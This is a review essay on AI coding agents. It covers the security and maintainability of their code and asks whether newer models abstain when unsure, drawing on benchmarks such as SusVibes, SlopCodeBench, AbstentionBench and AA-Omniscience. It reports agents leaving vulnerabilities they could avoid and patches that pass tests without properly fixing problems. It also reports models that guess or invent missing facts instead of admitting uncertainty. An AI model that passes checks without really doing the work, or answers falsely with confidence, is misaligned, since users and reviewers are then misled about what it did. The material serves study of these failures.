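The rate of secure, working code rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure, working code for 97 more tasks than before, nearly doubling its total. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for five more, which could easily be chance.

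The sentence asking for security had little effect on functionality, so the agents did not gain security by leaving out risky features. They also do not seem to have been sacrificing security to get their programs working, or functionality would have dropped when they paid more attention to security. They could have written much more secure code with almost no loss of functionality, but did not do so until the user asked.

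Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol left the vulnerability in nearly half of its working programs, and the other three models left it in more than half. The experiment used only one wording of the reminder and one attempt per task, and it left out Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the most and least secure models in the main test.

### Default behaviour and missing ability

The reminder changed only the request, so the additional secure programs must have come from abilities the models already had. With the reminder, the share of all GPT-5.6 Sol attempts that worked but were insecure fell from 64% to 41%. At least a third of its security failures therefore came from default behaviour rather than a lack of ability. The figure is about a quarter for GLM-5.3 and a fifth for Qwen3.8-Max. These are minimum estimates, because a better prompt might have prevented more of these failures.

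The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because a general reminder is a poor test of whether a model knows how to code securely. An agent may know how to restrict a YAML parser and still not realise that the import is the dangerous part of the task. Some defences also depend on facts that the specification leaves out, such as which data a user may see, and the reminder barely helped with those. Wu and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. This is plausible for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which hardly responded to the reminder and which the experts had found weakest on basic defences.

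The results without a reminder point to inconsistency as another cause. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a secure, working solution for 63 of the 150 vulnerabilities at one scope or more, but for only 12 at all three. In the other 51 cases, it failed on at least one version of a problem that it solved at another scope. Some of those failures were programs that did not work, but a model that sometimes avoids a vulnerability does not simply lack the knowledge. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model wrote a secure, working solution, and the experiment cannot distinguish ignorance from inattention in these cases.

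Telling the agent which weakness to avoid tests its ability to write secure code more directly. In the single-function tests described in the previous section, such guidance removed most of the insecure code. If it helped agents as much, most of their failures would come from not noticing the danger.

### SusVibes and the limits of a hint

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the security of an agent's code using SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting the agent's code with little or no review. Each task asks for a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely and later repaired. Most of the tests come from the projects, and experts revised those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

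Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, which let a model read files and run commands. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, an open-source framework, passed the functional tests most often, on 57.0% of tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. In one of them, a password check returned early for certain accounts, so an attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist.

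The SusVibes prompt included a general reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", although the feature requests themselves do not mention security. The benchmark's headline figures therefore reflect how agents behave with that reminder. Zhao and colleagues did not report results without it, so SusVibes cannot show how much it helped.

They tested two additions to it, again with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In the first, the agent chose the most relevant weaknesses from a list before it began. In the second, they told the agent which type of weakness the task involved.

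| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Both additions helped a little, by five and six tasks out of 186. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it also broke more programs, perhaps because it concentrated on security and neglected the requested feature. It picked about seven types of weakness per task but often missed the right one.

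Nearly three quarters of the working solutions remained insecure even though the hint named the weakness, which should have removed most of the difficulty of noticing it. This is the best evidence here that agents lack some of the necessary ability, but the hint gave only the weakness's catalogue entry, without saying where in the project it applied or how to prevent it. The experiment also used Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and nobody has published the same experiment with a model as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol.

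### Does asking for security break the program?

Earlier work found that security prompts can have drawbacks. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications from scratch in 392 tasks, then attacked the running programs. They could exploit about half of the programs that worked. They compared prompts with no security reminder, a general reminder and a list of the relevant weaknesses, and suggested that models may know how to write secure code but not be steered towards writing it.

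*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports that general security reminders consistently make reasoning models' code less likely to work. Wu and colleagues found no such consistent effect, possibly because their agents could run the code they wrote and fix whatever a new security check had broken, which a model that answers only once cannot do.

A reminder can also fail when the user's request is unsafe. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, prompts with security guidance reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. The guidance was more specific than a one-sentence reminder and often named the risks to avoid. But when the requested function conflicted with good security practice, 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable after the researchers added the guidance. The study did not test whether the code worked,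 so it may overstate the overall improvement.

### Newer models on SusVibes

The security company Endor Labs runs an adapted version of SusVibes on new models as they appear. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* covers results up to June 2026, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) adds results up to September. The table shows Anthropic's models running in its own agent framework, Claude Code.

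| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

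From Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, functionality improved greatly, but the share of working solutions that were insecure stayed the same. Security also improved in later Claude models. OpenAI's models show a similar recent gain, with the share of solutions that were both working and secure rising from 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate this progress.

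The size of the gain depends on whether fixes recalled from memory count as passes. The fixes have been public for years, and Endor Labs fails a solution if the agent appears to have recalled the published fix. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the scores both ways. When recalled fixes count, Opus 5 rises to 46.4% and overtakes Fable 5.1, which scores 41.3%. By that count, 59% of Fable 5's working solutions are insecure, compared with 56% of Fable 5.1's, so most of the apparent improvement between those two models disappears. Scores also depend on the coding tool that runs the model. Endor Labs reports that Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor, about ten points more than in Claude Code.

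Endor Labs also asks agents to follow security best practices, so its results show that newer agents respond better to a general request for security, but not how much they have improved when nobody asks for it.

Despite the improvement, companies that use these agents still need to review their code. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, and the functional tests did not show which ones. Haynes estimates that the run cost $672 in computing and that checking all 156 by hand, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800.

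## Is code from newer agents easier to maintain?

Code from newer agents has not become steadily easier to maintain. On the one benchmark with results for several generations of agents, the structure of OpenAI models' code improved up to GPT-5.5 and then got worse, while that of Anthropic models' code improved only recently. More direct experiments measure how often an agent succeeds at building on existing code. Agents succeed less often with agent-written code than with human-written code, but nobody has repeated these experiments across generations of models.

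### Why a single test run misses maintainability

Maintainability is how easy code is to change later. Two programs that behave identically pass the same functional tests, even if adding a feature takes an hour in one and a week in the other.

For example, the first version of a command-line tool for searching source code might only have to search Python files. Later versions must also handle JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, rewrite what they find, and finally support three more languages. A programmer who scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version will still pass all of its tests, and those assumptions will only cause problems when someone asks for the second version.

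This tool is one of 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to reveal such effects. The problems are divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each one, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote at the previous checkpoint, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal structure and has to work with it at later checkpoints. Hidden tests check both the new requirements and the old ones.

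None of the 15 models in the study completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints.

### How agents' code erodes

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the structure of the code. Their main measure, erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions it contains plus one. They gave each function a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of lines, and calculated how much of the program's total mass sits in very complex functions:

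- mass = CC × √(lines of code)
- erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the search tool has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Print the results | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Search the files | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

Only the last function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.80. Splitting it into four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 6 or less, would reduce erosion to zero without changing what the program does.

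Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Programs averaged about 4 highly complex functions at the first checkpoint and 24 at the last. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop that repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options.

A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. It rose in 75.5% of runs.

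Human programmers' code erodes too, but less. Erosion averaged 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents, and it rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects with enough history to measure. The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step, but that comparison is weak because each checkpoint adds a sizeable feature to a small, new program, while a step in a large project's history may barely change it. The difference in average erosion is harder to dismiss, since even hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, averaged 0.33.

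### Successive models on the same benchmark

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, adds models released since the original study. The table combines both sets of results. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
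| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | High | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.66 | 0.38 | 14.3% |
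| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |

Up to GPT-5.5, erosion fell by a third in OpenAI's models and rose slightly in Anthropic's. The rise from Opus 4.5 to 4.7 is small enough to be partly chance, but the code's structure certainly did not improve, even though Opus 4.7 passed the core tests at 66% of checkpoints and Opus 4.5 at only 58%.

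The newer results reverse both trends. They are harder to compare because the effort settings differ, but it is fairly clear that higher effort reduces erosion, since all three models that Snorkel AI lists at two settings had less erosion at the higher one. Opus 5.5 had less erosion than Opus 4.7 even at a lower setting, so Anthropic's improvement is probably real. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had more erosion than GPT-5.5 despite a higher setting, so OpenAI's earlier progress did not continue.

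Code can also have low verbosity but high erosion. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was below the human projects' average of 0.19, but its erosion was still far above theirs.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of older models, also found no simple link between working code and well-structured code. It ran three static analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench contest problems. Maintainability varied more between models than reliability or security did. Models that solved more problems generally wrote longer and more complex programs, which gave the tools more to flag.

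Some of those issues only reflect the length of the programs. Among correct programs by Qwen3-235B, one tool reported 5 issues per program on easy problems and 14 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. Programs that passed the tests also had slightly better maintainability scores than programs that failed. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval, the models that solved more problems tended to write cleaner code. The relationship between correctness and quality therefore depends on the tasks. Contest solutions are also poorly suited to studying maintainability, because people rarely have to change them.

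### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether two prompts could slow the decay in code written by GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and oversized functions. The other told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the effect. In the abstract, initial erosion and verbosity fall by up to a third, but elsewhere initial erosion falls by up to 62%. The averages over whole runs are the easiest figures to check. With the list of bad habits, erosion was 34% lower for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% lower for GPT-5.4 and 58% lower for GPT-5.5, while verbosity was 28% to 36% lower. By these averages, the abstract's figure is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion.

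With the prompts, the agents started with cleaner code, but it generally deteriorated about as fast as it did without them. The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from the first checkpoint to the last when it was given the list of bad habits.

The prompts that made the code cleaner also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average, and the agents passed all the tests slightly less often. GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list, or 11 fewer checkpoints out of 196.

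As with the security reminders in the previous section, agents wrote better code when given a few lines of instruction than they did by default. But the instructions told them to avoid "god functions", which is almost exactly what erosion measures. An agent can improve its erosion score by splitting a large function into arbitrary pieces, without making the program any easier to change.

Newer agents seem much better at redesigning a system when that is the whole task. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents rewrite the live collaboration system of a document tool that kept crashing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while two human senior engineers scored 89 and 96. The benchmark has only one task on one codebase, so the exact scores mean little, but the improvement is large.

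### Does agent-written code make the next change harder?

Erosion matters only if it makes later changes harder, and in SlopCodeBench it hardly did. Its correlation was −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with that checkpoint's cost. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Complex functions may cause more trouble for human programmers than for agents, but the benchmark did not test this.

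Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured the cost of change directly. They started from four existing benchmarks, in which an agent has to fix or extend a real project. Their method, CodeThread, adds a step before each task:

1. The researchers delete the contents of the relevant functions, and an agent writes them again.
2. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the project's existing tests and has not already solved the benchmark task by accident.
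3. The same agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human code.

The task, agent and final tests are the same both times, so any consistent difference must come from the starting code. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on its own code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
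|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Two of the benchmarks have too few tasks to provide much evidence. Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual amounts to one task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench amounts to two. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, which has the most tasks and the largest changes. Three models did clearly worse there on their own code, while GPT-5 did not.

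Each agent attempted each task only once per starting point, so some of the differences are due to luck. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. In 36% of these, it succeeded when it started from agent-written code.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which starting point would do better. They found that it mattered whether the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human one, for example by returning an empty value where the human code would raise an error. When it did, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.8 times as high. The existing tests had not caught these differences, but later work could depend on them. Standard measures of the inherited code, including its complexity and length, did not predict the outcome.

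Even so, the features together explained only a small part of the outcomes. A language model that examined the failures traced only about a fifth to a change in input or error handling, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three changes to real Python projects. The agents attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Across 1,996 such pairs, their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. Much of this gap may come from plain bugs in the agents' earlier changes.

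Pan and colleagues kept agent code that failed the existing tests, whereas Patel and colleagues discarded it. In two thirds of cases, the code an agent inherited from itself was already failing tests for an earlier change. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then did 2.7 points better than on the developers' code, a difference that was not statistically significant.

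This appears to conflict with CodeThread, where agents did worse even though the inherited code had passed its tests. The size of the changes may explain the difference, since poor structure is more likely to interfere with a large change. In half of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the developers' version changed 17 lines or fewer, whereas performance in CodeThread fell most clearly on SWE-bench Pro, where a typical task involves several files.

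If leftover bugs cause most maintenance problems, code from newer agents should be easier to maintain, because it fails fewer tests. But neither study compared successive generations of the same model.

### What project maintainers reject

Another way to judge maintainability is to ask the people who maintain the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary.

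After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Not all of the rejections were about maintainability, since some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons patches fell short changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

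The maintainers' approval rate rose over these releases, but by about 10 points a year less than the test score. METR considers this weak evidence of a widening gap, because the difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when only the leading model at each point in time is included. The agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the rejections may overstate how far the patches were from acceptable. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

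### What reverted changes can reveal

The most reassuring evidence comes from a company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and it did not rise among developers who took up AI tools. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

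This is good evidence against a sudden surge in broken code, but weak evidence about maintainability. Developers revert a change when it causes a visible problem, usually soon after it goes in. A change that works but is awkward to build on usually stays, and becomes harder to remove as more code depends on it. He et al. themselves warn that reverts don't measure maintainability.

The company's reviewers also had less opportunity to notice such problems. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews replaced much of the lost human review. A falling revert rate could therefore partly reflect fewer people checking the code. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, but the data could not show whether the bugs were in old code or in new AI-written code.

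Earlier research on human developers has produced mixed results. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI help. They also cite their own earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, in which development sped up briefly but the code became more complex in the long run.

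## Do more capable models admit more readily what they do not know?

More capable models answer more questions correctly, but they are not consistently more likely to decline questions they can't answer. On a benchmark of difficult factual questions, recent Claude models give fewer wrong answers mainly because they answer more questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 does so mainly by declining to answer. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, size had almost no effect on how often they declined unanswerable questions, and training them to reason made them decline less often.

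### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Abstention means declining to answer. A model can improve on one of these without improving on the others.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Success rate | Difference |
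|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The model is well calibrated when it is unsure and overconfident when it is nearly certain. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the differences, weighted by the number of answers:

(20 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 20) / 100 = 13 points, or 0.13

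A model can be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and still be unhelpful. This model got 63 answers right, so it could reach an ECE of 0 by stating 63% every time, but the user would not know which answers to trust. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 63% every time would give this model a Brier score of 0.23, while stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would give it a score of 0.

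Abstention is a separate decision. If the model answered only when it was at least 90% confident, it would avoid 22 errors per 100 questions but withhold 28 correct answers. Its accuracy would fall from 63% to 35%, though many users might prefer that it abstain in this way.

### Why pretraining rewards calibration

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that one continuation follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives the first a probability of p, its average loss is

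−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. It is lowest when p matches the true frequency, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the point from single words to whole statements. If a model gave too much probability overall to the statements it treats as likely, training could reduce the loss by scaling those probabilities down. A well-trained model should therefore have little of this error left. This is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it concerns only one dividing line between likely and unlikely statements. It also concerns how well the model matches text rather than whether the statements are true, so a well-calibrated model will predict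 a misconception where people usually repeat one.

Early measurements fitted this account. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), cited in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of their chance of being right. But a plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became much less so after post-training with reinforcement learning.

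### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and zero by saying "I don't know". Even an unlikely guess therefore scores at least as well on average as admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors, which the test would state in its instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test demands. The expected score for answering is

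p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |

(The paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

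The penalty works as intended only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. The overconfident model in the first table would answer the questions on which it is 90% confident, but it is right on only 70% of them, so it would lose an average of 0.2 points per answer.

### How much does the guessing incentive explain?

Kalai and colleagues use this incentive in a two-part explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

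The first part concerns pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The proof treats the model as a judge that accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a high enough probability. It shows that, roughly,

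rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of statements misjudged

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model will therefore have an error rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This minimum depends on the data and not on the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text would have the same minimum.

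Hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that post-training has not moved models further in that direction because of how benchmarks are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, grade answers as simply right or wrong, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on them will tend to produce one that guesses.

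The mathematics of the incentive is hard to dispute, but its practical importance is less certain. Kalai and colleagues base their case for its importance on a survey of benchmarks, and they do not show experimentally that changing the grading changes a model. Companies that compete on the same leaderboards have also produced models that abstain at very different rates, so leaderboards cannot be the only influence.

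Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates three such influences: the reward used in training, the benchmarks that decide which models look best, and a company's product decisions. He accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models, and argues that rescoring benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient to close it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, clarifying questions and the difference between a small error and a serious one.

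### Size and reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models abstain on questions that have no definite answer as asked. A typical question gives the dose per kilogram of a dog's medicine and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on false premises, others leave out necessary information, and others ask about things nobody knows. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

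Size made almost no difference to abstention. Averaged over the datasets, Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 70 or 405 billion. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. More accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit for one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (fragments of text), accuracy rose, but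 abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

This comparison covers only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, so it does not show the effect of reinforcement learning from test results. Tülu 3 provides better evidence of that effect because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Imitation and preference training generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The next stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correctness trains models to answer definitively even when they should not.

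Ravikumar describes a similar result by Yin and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train a model on school mathematics problems that involved no tools. After this training, the model was more likely to call unavailable tools. It had apparently learned to always produce an answer, even in tasks very different from the ones where training rewarded this.

The models may have more information about their limits than their answers show. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models.

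AbstentionBench used a small language model to grade responses, and its grades matched human labels only 88% of the time. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are better evidence about the effects of size and training methods than about current models.

### Where factual errors have fallen

More recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions that do have answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no access to search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The benchmark reports two main measures besides accuracy:

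- net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The net score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer, rather than by the number of answers it gave. A model that knows almost everything can therefore have a high rate if it guesses at the rest, while one that knows nothing and always abstains has a rate of zero.

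In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its models' low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy.

The table shows how the results have changed. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and the last row uses a newer version of the benchmark.

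| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Anthropic's models improved by gaining knowledge. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 12% for Fable 5.2, but the hallucination rate did not fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 had beaten the previous leader mainly through higher accuracy. Some later models guessed more. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, published by The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when it was unsure and that its hallucination rate rose to 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found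 that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than Fable 5, and that the two effects cancelled out.

Guessing more can raise a model's score if its answers are usually right. Of Fable 5.2's answers that were clearly right or wrong, 87% were right, so with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it gained far more points by answering than it lost. Only 44% of GPT-5's were right, so it would have scored higher by not answering.

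Google's models developed differently. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that on its own FACTS benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory and 55% fewer when it could search. Yet The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that both models had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. Up to Gemini 3 Pro, Google's models had also improved by knowing or finding more.

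That changed with Gemini 4. Its hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest of any model on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, about a third of Fable 5.2's share. Its net score is no higher than 64, so it answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. If it guessed as readily as Gemini 3 Pro did, it would answer at least 30% of the questions wrongly, so most of the reduction in its errors must come from abstention. xAI's models show a similar change. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 17% for a version of Grok 4.20.

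Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67, but the ranking depends on the penalty. With the 3-point penalty for a threshold of 75%, its score would be about 43, and Gemini 4 would overtake it by getting just half of the questions right. Someone who can easily check an answer may prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who will act on it without checking may be better off with Gemini 4.

Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Scores from different versions are therefore only roughly comparable, but the harder test cannot explain Fable 5.2's higher accuracy.

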